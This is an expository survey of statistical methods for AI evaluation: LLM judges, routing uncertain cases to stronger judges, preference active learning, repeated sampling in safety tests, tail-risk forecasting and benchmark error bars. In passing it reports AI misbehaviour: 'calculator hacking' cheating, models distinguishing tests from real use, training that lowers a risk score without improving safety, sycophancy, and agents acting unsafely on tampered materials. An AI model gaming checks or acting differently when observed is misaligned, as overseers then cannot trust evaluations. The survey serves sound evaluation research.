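*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines the distortion that arises when a rating form allows only one answer. A rater who thinks both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable has to pick one. Suppose 30 of 100 raters accept only "toxic", 30 accept only "not toxic" and 40 accept either. "Toxic" gets 40 votes if a quarter of the last group picks it and 60 if three quarters do, so the majority label can change even though nobody's view of the text has.

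A judge could therefore interpret a text exactly as people do and still fail the usual validation because it resolves ambiguous cases differently. Another could match the 40–60 vote without finding anything ambiguous. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The judge selected by the usual validation performed 34 per cent worse than the one selected by a method that accounted for this ambiguity.

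The remedy is to ask raters and judges for every answer they consider reasonable, much as Chua and colleagues did. For a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option serves the same purpose, as long as raters are told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

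## Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge or an expert

A developer can use a cheap evaluator's uncertainty to decide which cases to send to a more expensive one, a method called routing or a cascade. The cheap evaluator judges every case and returns a verdict with a measure of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the developer accepts the verdict. Otherwise the second evaluator, such as a reasoning model or a human expert, judges the case afresh, and its verdict replaces the first one.

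Suppose a weaker judge is right on 85 per cent of pairs and a stronger judge on 95 per cent. Sending a random 30 per cent of pairs to the stronger judge gives an overall accuracy of 88 per cent. Sending the 30 per cent the weaker judge is least sure about gives 93.5 per cent for the same number of calls, if the weaker judge is right on 95 per cent of the remaining pairs and the stronger judge is right on 90 per cent of those it is sent.

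A strong judge can correct ignorance, but people will still disagree. When the cheap evaluator predicts 50 per cent because people are evenly split, the strong judge can at best confirm the tie, whereas it may correct a large error if the prediction is 50 per cent because the responses are unfamiliar. A router therefore needs a measure of ignorance as well as total uncertainty. The distinction matters less for questions with a right answer, where most uncertainty is ignorance.

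### A reward model that calls a judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a router designed to measure only ignorance. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 human-labelled pairs to read two responses together and predict which one people prefer. Its last layer produces a preference strength g and an uncertainty u. The value of u is close to 1 for familiar pairs and grows with distance from the training data, much as it would in a Bayesian last layer. The predicted probability is sigmoid(g/u), so unfamiliarity also pulls it towards 50 per cent. A g near zero may reflect real disagreement, so the router ignores g and calls DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, only when u exceeds a threshold.

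The table compares this router's accuracy with that of random routing with the same number of calls. RM-Bench tests whether evaluators detect subtle errors and whether style biases their judgments.

| Pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench, by uncertainty | RewardBench, at random | RM-Bench, by uncertainty | RM-Bench, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| About 2% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
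| 9–11% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24–27% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 42–44% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

At the highest partial rate, the router achieved 86 per cent of the possible improvement on RewardBench and 69 per cent on RM-Bench, compared with 36 and 45 per cent for random routing. Counting judge calls slightly overstates the router's advantage, because the judge takes longer on the pairs the router selects. But the router also did better for about the same running time. On RewardBench, sending 24 per cent of pairs by uncertainty took 540 seconds and gave 90.6 per cent accuracy, while sending 42 per cent at random took 541 seconds and gave 89.1 per cent.

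But random routing is a weak baseline. Comparing it with routing the pairs that have the weakest predicted preference would show whether separating ignorance from disagreement helps here.

Xu and colleagues then used the router in reinforcement learning. The policy generated four responses to each prompt, and each response's training signal was its average predicted advantage over the other three. When the router sent a pair to the judge, the judge's verdict replaced the graded prediction for that pair with either zero for a tie or a fixed advantage for the winner, large enough to imply near certainty.

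The trained policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, was 29.8 per cent with about 18 per cent of pairs sent to the judge, compared with 28.5 per cent with random routing and 28.1 per cent with no judge. On AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, the win rates were 26.5, 26.0 and 25.4 per cent. These gains are small and may be partly due to chance. Sending 6 per cent of pairs at random lowered the Arena-Hard win rate to 26.5 per cent, even though the judge is more accurate than the model it replaced.

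### Setting the threshold

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used total uncertainty to decide which cases to send to a stronger judge, on tasks that mostly have a right answer. The cheaper judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Jev costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The researchers showed Jev each pair of responses in both orders, averaged its probabilities, and called GPT-6 Astra when the likelier verdict had a probability below 90 per cent. They chose this threshold using 96 labelled pairs, then tested it on 1,610 others.

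| Test pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (harder) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| All | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31% | 41% |

A cascade can beat its stronger judge if, among the cheap judge's verdicts that it accepts, the cheap judge is right and the strong one wrong more often than the reverse. But some of the cascade's lead on RewardBench may come from faulty labels. A member of the team re-judged disputed items from the benchmark without seeing the labels or verdicts, and agreed with GPT-6 on 17 of 29 disagreements and with Jev on only 5.

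A threshold chosen on a small sample can fail on other data. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the stronger judge, the same selection rule gave a threshold of 70 per cent, and the cascade's accuracy on JudgeBench was 4.8 points lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from JudgeBench.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter rule, which picks the lowest threshold that keeps even a pessimistic estimate of the lost accuracy within two points. The estimate is the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval. With about 100 labels, this rule reduced the risk of losing more than two points from about 45 to 5 per cent. In a live test on two new sets of difficult questions, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2 per cent, but it escalated 74 per cent of pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

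### Confident errors that nobody checks

Routing fails when the weaker evaluator is confident and wrong, because the case is never sent to the stronger one. On RM-Bench, Li and colleagues found that when Jev was at least 90 per cent confident, it was wrong on 1.5 per cent of pairs in which the better response was more elaborately written, and on 7.9 per cent of pairs in which the worse response was more elaborately written. A confidence threshold of 99 per cent would have matched GPT-6's accuracy on the second group, but only by escalating 76 per cent of those pairs.

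In another task, Jev judged chatbot responses for hallucinations without a reference text. Its confidence averaged 91 per cent, but it agreed with the human labels only 53.5 per cent of the time. No confidence threshold would have helped, because Jev's confidence was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

A stronger judge may fail to correct an error because it makes the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three inexpensive LLM judges on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. On Jev's most confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same answer 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Cascades that started with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. When the second stage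 used more expensive models from the same developers, the largest gain was 1.7 points. Some of the shared errors may reflect a difference in standards, since Jev and the LLM judges gave lower ratings than people on most of the graded scales.

The stronger judge was more useful on JudgeBench, where GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors. Those questions involve mathematics, code and logic, so a model that reasons at length can work out answers that Jev cannot. Extra reasoning helps less when both models misread what people want from a response.

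A developer can estimate how many confident errors are accepted by having people check a random sample of the accepted verdicts. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the true error rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, as long as later cases resemble the sample. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) notes that a heuristic threshold does not guarantee any limit on this rate, and proposes a method that controls it. In that method, an uncertain judge searches the web for evidence, judges again, and passes the case to a person only if it is still uncertain.

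### Spending expert labels on ignorance

Ryan Lail of the company Composo AI developed a way to separate a judge's ignorance from disagreement among experts. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026), an LLM judge predicts how a pool of experts would divide over an item. A small regression, fitted to labels already collected, estimates how many expert labels that prediction is worth. The method then adds the item's real labels to get its total evidence, and splits total uncertainty as follows:

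H(m) = E[H(p)] + I

Here p is the pool's true split, m is the current estimate of it, and H is entropy, which is highest for an even split. E[H(p)] is the expected disagreement. The ignorance, I, is how much one more label is expected to reveal about p.

Entropy depends on the estimated split and not on the evidence behind it. Suppose the estimate for two items is 60–40, one resting on a prediction worth five labels and the other on the same prediction plus ten real labels. Their entropy is identical. Under squared error, the expected benefit of one more label is

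(1 − Σ m_j²)/(total evidence + 1)²

where m_j is the estimated share of label j. This gives 0.0133 for the first item and 0.0019 for the second, so a label for the first is worth seven times as much.

Lail first tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice, for which the true probabilities were known. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, saw a verbal description of each die. Estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's error and only 0.08 with true disagreement. The judge's stated confidence did not reliably indicate its accuracy. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the die, and 15 when it was so informative that the judge made almost no error.

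The test on human disagreement used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs for which 100 people had each judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Each method chose a tenth of the pairs for further labels. Lail measured error as the sum of the absolute differences between estimated and actual vote shares. With the same number of labels, ranking by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, 83 per cent more than the 8.2 removed by ranking by total uncertainty. Total uncertainty did no better than random choice, which removed 8.3.

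But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3 units, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result for ignorance. The regression had given every prediction nearly the same weight, about five labels' worth, so the ranking depended mostly on label counts. The experiment therefore supports directing labels to items with little evidence, but does not show that the method can detect which of a judge's predictions are poor. The advantage over total uncertainty was also exploratory. Lail's planned main test used the squared-error formula, which removed 12.7 units, and its lead over total uncertainty was inconclusive.

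### Choosing which comparisons to label

Developers can also use uncertainty to decide which preference pairs to label before training, a form of active learning. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, did this with existing human labels on summaries of Reddit posts. Their method needed 33 per cent fewer labels than choosing pairs at random to predict preferences equally well on other Reddit summaries, and 68 per cent fewer on news summaries.

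Choosing pairs by epistemic uncertainty alone did not reduce the number of labels needed on the Reddit summaries. A model that is uncertain about one pair is usually uncertain about similar pairs too, so only about 70 per cent of the prompts in each batch were distinct. Melo and colleagues solved this by adding a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen.

A pair of responses that improves a reward model a lot may still be poor training data for a policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) generated responses to each prompt with 30 language models, chose one pair and had an LLM judge label it. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points, for policies trained with DPO (averaged over four benchmarks) and for reward models.

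| Pair chosen for each prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain preference | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always the same large and small model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Labelling the pairs with the most uncertain preferences produced a worse policy than labelling random pairs, and did not produce a significantly better reward model. Choosing pairs with the largest plausible quality gap worked much better. This method uses uncertainty to give each response an optimistic and a pessimistic score, then picks the pair with the largest difference between one response's optimistic score and the other's pessimistic score. With this and a similar method, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced better policies than 60,000 labels on random pairs. But much of that benefit must come from the quality gap, because always pairing a large model's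 response with a small model's produced a slightly better policy without uncertainty estimates or labels.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a larger reduction in labels. Its method chose the pair of responses whose predicted preference varied most across 100 small networks, and matched ordinary RLHF with fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000. It also kept updating the policy as labels arrived, while the ordinary version collected all its labels on the initial model's responses. A version that kept updating but chose pairs at random also beat ordinary RLHF, so only part of the tenfold reduction comes from selection. A reward model, rather than human raters, provided the labels.

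*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found that selecting training pairs gave no consistent gain over choosing them at random, in models of up to 7 billion parameters trained with DPO on continually updated responses. The method selected prompts for which the policy's responses were least predictable, then pairs with a large estimated reward gap. Unpredictable responses are a doubtful sign of ignorance about preferences, which may explain part of the result. Selection did protect one fragile 2-billion-parameter model, which lost an average of 10 to 12 points on general benchmarks with random pairs and almost none with selected pairs.

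Selection also made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. That delay is hard to justify when an LLM supplies the labels cheaply, but it could be worthwhile when each label takes an expert's time.

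## Safety tests that sample each prompt once

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same harmful request may get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Each prompt therefore has a failure probability p, the chance that the model's response to it is unsafe. A safety test that sends the prompt once records a 0 or a 1 rather than p.

Suppose p is 0.001. The model passes a single test 99.9 per cent of the time. In n independent tries, the chance of at least one failure is

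1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is 63 per cent for 1,000 tries. Repeating the test reduces the uncertainty only slowly. If 100 independent tries produce no failures, p could still be about 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because a model with that failure rate would pass all 100 tries about 5 per cent of the time. The limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.001 takes about 3,000 tries without a failure.

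Testing many prompts once each gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure probability, but doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. Suppose a model fails on 10 of 1,000 prompts. It might always fail on those ten and never on the others, or it might fail 1 per cent of the time on all 1,000. In the first case, developers can find the ten prompts and work on them. In the second, retesting the same ten prompts would produce no failures 90 per cent of the time. Yet someone who tried any one of the 1,000 prompts 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

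### How often refusals change

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first released in December 2025, tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model responded to every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. An LLM judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

The label changed at least once for 18 to 28 per cent of requests, depending on the model. When only the seed varied, labels changed for an average of 7.8 per cent of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4 per cent at temperature 1. Some of these changes were only between refusal and partial compliance. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowered the average flip rate over all 20 settings from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent.

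To see how many samples a test needs, Larsen treated the most common label among Llama 3.1 8B's 20 responses to each request as the correct one. Agreement with that label was 92.5 per cent with one response, 95.1 per cent with three and 97.8 per cent with ten. The figures for larger samples are somewhat inflated, because Larsen drew the samples from the same 20 responses that determined the correct label.

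The most common label is also a questionable target for a safety test. If a model refuses a dangerous request 14 times and complies six times, the "correct" label is refusal, and a test that catches one of the six failures counts as wrong. A majority vote over more responses would make the verdict more stable but hide the 30 per cent failure rate. Evaluators who collect several responses should report how many were unsafe.

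Many of the unstable requests often led to full compliance. In 454 request-model pairs, at least one of the 20 responses complied fully. For half of these pairs, the expected number of tries before full compliance was two or fewer, so a few samples are enough to find them.

Broadwater (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on about 225 prompts in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*. With three responses per prompt at temperature 0, 82 per cent of prompt-model pairs showed no failures. Broadwater then collected between 20 and 100 responses per prompt, depending on the temperature. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 responses, and models with similar scores on the three-response test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

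Shallow tests undercount the prompts on which a model can fail, since more sampling can only reveal more of them. Broadwater concludes that such tests systematically underestimate risk, but this is not true of the average failure rate, which a single response per prompt estimates without bias.

### Why temperature 0 looks steadier

At temperature 0, one response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common of five labels for 98.7 per cent of Larsen's requests, compared with 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. The test at temperature 0 is therefore repeatable, but it may not describe the model that users will run at a higher temperature, because it leaves out the less likely responses, which may include the harmful ones.

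*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single response at temperature 0 can miss. They sent each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five models, once at temperature 0 and 10,000 times at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

| Model | One response, temperature 0 | 10,000 responses, temperature 1 |
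|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Most of the increase probably comes from the number of responses rather than the temperature, but the experiment changed both at once. The right-hand column is also very sensitive to mistakes by the LLM judge that labelled the responses. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63 per cent of the requests even if the model never failed. Its error rate was probably lower, because it flagged responses to only 18 per cent of the requests given to Olmo-3-7B.

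Failures can rise or fall as temperature increases. Broadwater found that failures by one small model, Gemma 3N, rose from 5.5 per cent of responses at temperature 0 to 7.6 per cent at temperature 1. In Larsen's study, full compliance was least common at temperature 1, possibly because the responses were less coherent. Developers can't apply a standard correction to results from temperature 0, so they should test at the temperature they plan to use in deployment.

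Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical responses. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the same text with all five seeds for 73 per cent of Larsen's requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18 per cent. The likely cause is rounding in the graphics processors, which can change the top choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. The judge also gave different labels to identical responses for 9 of the 154 requests where all five of Qwen's responses matched, so at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge.

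### Steady totals, changing cases

A benchmark's total can stay much the same while many individual results change. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test whether AI agents act unsafely when someone has tampered with the materials they work from. To check their results, they ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 three times on the same 60 cases, and it failed 25, 25 and 29 of them.

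The first two runs had the same number of failures, but not all in the same cases. The cases fall into six groups of ten. From the first run to the second, failures rose from two to six in one group and fell from four to one in another. Adding up the changes across all six groups shows that at least 12 cases had a different result.

Totals are steadier than individual results because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose each of 60 independent cases had a 44 per cent chance of failure. About half of the individual results would change from one run to the next, but the total number of failures would have a standard deviation of only about four.

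One response per prompt can be a sensible choice for estimating an average, although the average still needs an error bar. With a fixed budget, a new prompt usually adds more information than another response to an old one, because results vary between prompts as well as between runs of the same prompt. Repeated sampling matters when developers want to know about a particular prompt. If a model failed on it last month and the retrained version passes today, one response from each version can't show whether retraining fixed the problem.

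### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Measuring the rate of a rare failure by repeated sampling takes an impractical number of responses. If a prompt produces a failure with probability 1 in 10,000, a test with 10,000 responses finds no failures 37 per cent of the time. Estimating the rate with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value would take about a million responses.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They make a less safe copy of the model, collect responses from the copy, and then correct for how much more likely it was to produce them:

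estimated p = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · P_original(xᵢ)/P_copy(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to x_k are the copy's responses, h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one, and the P terms are the probabilities that the original model and the copy give to each whole response. Suppose half the copy's responses are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. Half the terms are then 1/5,000 and the rest are zero, so the estimate is 1 in 10,000.

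On the 313 harmful requests, the method's estimates from 1,000 responses generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The researchers report that it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, and it saved the most samples where failures were rarest.

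The failure rates measured by ordinary sampling are themselves uncertain, since ten failures in 10,000 responses are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. The comparison also leaves out requests that produced no failures in 10,000 responses, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion. If the original model can fail in a way that the copy rarely does, a few hundred samples probably won't include that failure, and the estimate will be too low. Making the copy requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

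Even an accurate failure probability for one prompt may be a poor estimate for the same request in other words. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, none meant to defeat the safety training. The rewordings often shifted the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million in the original wording to 19 per cent in the worst rewording. A developer therefore needs to know how failure probabilities vary across the prompts users will send.

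### Forecasting the worst prompt

Because a deployed model may receive billions of prompts, its riskiest prompt will probably be worse than any in the test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how much worse with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of each test prompt.
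2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score higher than ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the score of the riskiest of n prompts.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 fails once in 10⁶ responses and the riskiest in 1,000 fails once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies that it will shrink by a third again with every tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then fail about 0.2 per cent of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent.

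Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value method.

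Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which a model can compute in a single pass. This takes much less compute than sampling, but it misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full responses per prompt and looked for a keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would fail more than half the time. Angell and colleagues propose importance sampling, which could estimate harm directly instead of relying on one specific text.

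The forecast assumes that the highest scores keep following the straight line far beyond the test set, and that the test set contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) set out and test both assumptions in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test set of a million prompts will almost certainly contain none like it, so its ten highest scores would not reveal that such prompts exist. A deployment with ten billion prompts would contain about 100 of them.

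The method did poorly on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to show a large error, a forecast made from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

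Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. A version that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. However, a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in the training.

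### Testing on real conversations

Developers can make a test set resemble deployment by building it from past use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last response and had an unreleased model write a new one. An LLM grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new responses, then did the same for real use after the release. OpenAI now uses this method in its safety reviews, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

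Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a standard test built from difficult prompts. The models also classified the simulation as a test about as rarely as they did real use, and far less often than they did traditional evaluations.

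The simulation was less impressive when rates changed little. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that every kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. Its worst forecast was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2.

When Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, most of the large errors remained, so differences between old and new conversations were not the main cause of the largest errors. The result points to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behave differently. The researchers estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the environment. This gives some support to the assumption that past prompts resemble future ones, at least between successive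 versions of one product. The study excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and use through OpenAI's programming interface, where the prompts may be quite different.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's conversations, so OpenAI repeated the exercise with WildChat, an older public dataset. The forecasts were still roughly proportional to the real rates, with a correlation of 0.65.

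The simulation takes only one response per conversation, which is enough to estimate an average over many conversations but not to detect very rare failures. Williams and colleagues put the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003 per cent of responses. At that rate, a model that gave a billion responses a day could misbehave 30,000 times daily.

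## Benchmark scores and their error bars

A model that answers 160 of 200 benchmark questions correctly scores 80 per cent. Another 200 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. If the questions are independent, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 74 to 86 per cent. Halving its width would take four times as many questions.

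The formula understates the error when questions are related. Suppose the 200 questions come in 40 groups of five, with each group about a single passage. A model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large. The standard error rises to 4.9 points and the interval widens to 70–90 per cent.

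When two models answer the same questions, evaluators can compare them more precisely question by question than by using their separate intervals. Suppose a second model scores 76 per cent to the first model's 80, and the two differ on 20 questions, of which the first gets 14 right and the second gets 6. Treating the scores as independent gives the four-point gap a standard error of 4.1 points. Comparing the models question by question reduces it to 2.2 points, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out.

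### One benchmark or all similar questions

The right error bar also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

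Suppose the model's answers vary from run to run. The variance of a single result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and perhaps 0.12 of that reflects differences in difficulty between questions and 0.04 reflects inconsistency on the same question. With 200 questions, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
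| 5 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.4 |

Repeated runs can establish how well the model does on these 200 questions, but they provide little information about how well it would do on others. An evaluator who treats five runs of 200 questions as 1,000 independent questions gets a standard error of 1.3 points, which is wrong both for the model's accuracy on these questions and for its accuracy on questions beyond them.

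Keller and colleagues applied the distinction to 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication. A mixed model, which estimates question difficulty and model ability together, gave the narrowest valid intervals for generalised accuracy, but it requires additional assumptions about the data. All the intervals for generalised accuracy also depend on the benchmark's questions being a fair sample of the wider population, which is doubtful if the designers chose them because they were difficult or because they were easy to grade.

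The mixed model also shows what kind of variation lies behind a score. The tested models averaged about 83 per cent on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. They were more consistent on each table question than on each fallacy question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another.

Agents often get several attempts at a task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the randomness of individual attempts from differences between tasks, and give error estimates for three measures: the average pass rate, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the chance that all k succeed. Suppose one agent always passes half its tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 50 per cent chance on every attempt at every task. Both average a 50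 per cent pass rate. With three attempts per task, the first agent succeeds at least once on 50 per cent of tasks, and all three times on those same tasks. The second succeeds at least once 87.5 per cent of the time, and all three times 12.5 per cent of the time.

### Hierarchical models

Evaluation data often have several levels, such as repeated attempts at a task, tasks within a topic, and topics within a broader domain. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a method for such data from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. For one model tested in several domains, it works as follows:

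1. Treat the number of correct answers in each domain as the result of n independent tries with an unknown success rate p.
2. Convert p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value from minus to plus infinity.
3. Assume that the log-odds of all the domains come from one normal distribution with an unknown mean and spread. Further levels, such as topics within a domain, repeat this step.
4. Choose prior distributions for the unknown quantities, which state what values are plausible before seeing the results.
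5. Have a computer draw thousands of sets of values, favouring those that fit both the results and the priors. The narrowest range containing 95 per cent of the draws for a success rate is its interval.

The third step lets domains with little data borrow information from the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose that domain scores average 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that a model gets nine of ten questions right in a new domain. Its raw score of 90 per cent has a standard error of about 9.5 points, so the evidence from the ten questions and from the other domains deserves nearly equal weight, and the pooled estimate is about 76 per cent. With 900 of 1,000 questions right, the estimate would be 89.7 per cent, because the domain's own data would far outweigh the rest. (This calculation uses percentages for simplicity, whereas HiBayES pools log-odds.)

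Luettgau and colleagues tested HiBayES on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated the model's success rate at 47 per cent on coding, with a 95 per cent interval of 44 to 49, and 84 per cent on reasoning, with an interval of 83 to 85. The ordinary formula for a 95 per cent interval gives almost the same ranges, as expected with so many questions. The conventional error bars that Luettgau and colleagues describe as much narrower are narrower because they show one standard error.

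The overall score changed more. Pooling all 8,025 answers gives about 78 per cent, because most of the questions test reasoning, the higher-scoring domain. HiBayES puts the overall score midway between the two domains, whose scores average about 66 per cent. The difference comes from weighting the domains equally, which an evaluator can also do without a hierarchical model. The hierarchical model adds an interval for the overall score, which was wide because it is hard to predict from two very different domains how the tested model would do in a third.

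Hierarchical models should help more when data are scarce. Luettgau and colleagues analysed four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task. The models usually passed or failed a task on every attempt, so ten attempts at one task gave much less information than ten different tasks would have. A version of HiBayES that gave each task its own success rate fitted these results better than one that did not. In that version, more reasoning improved o3-mini's results at every level of difficulty, but o1's only on easy and medium tasks.

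*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares hierarchical models with three alternatives. Two, ordinary confidence intervals and a bootstrap over individual questions, ignore the grouping of the data. According to the paper, such methods gave biased estimates of performance and could make differences between models look significant when they were not. The third, the cluster bootstrap, draws whole groups of results at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times to see how much the score varies. This method respects the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agentic benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster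 bootstrap's.

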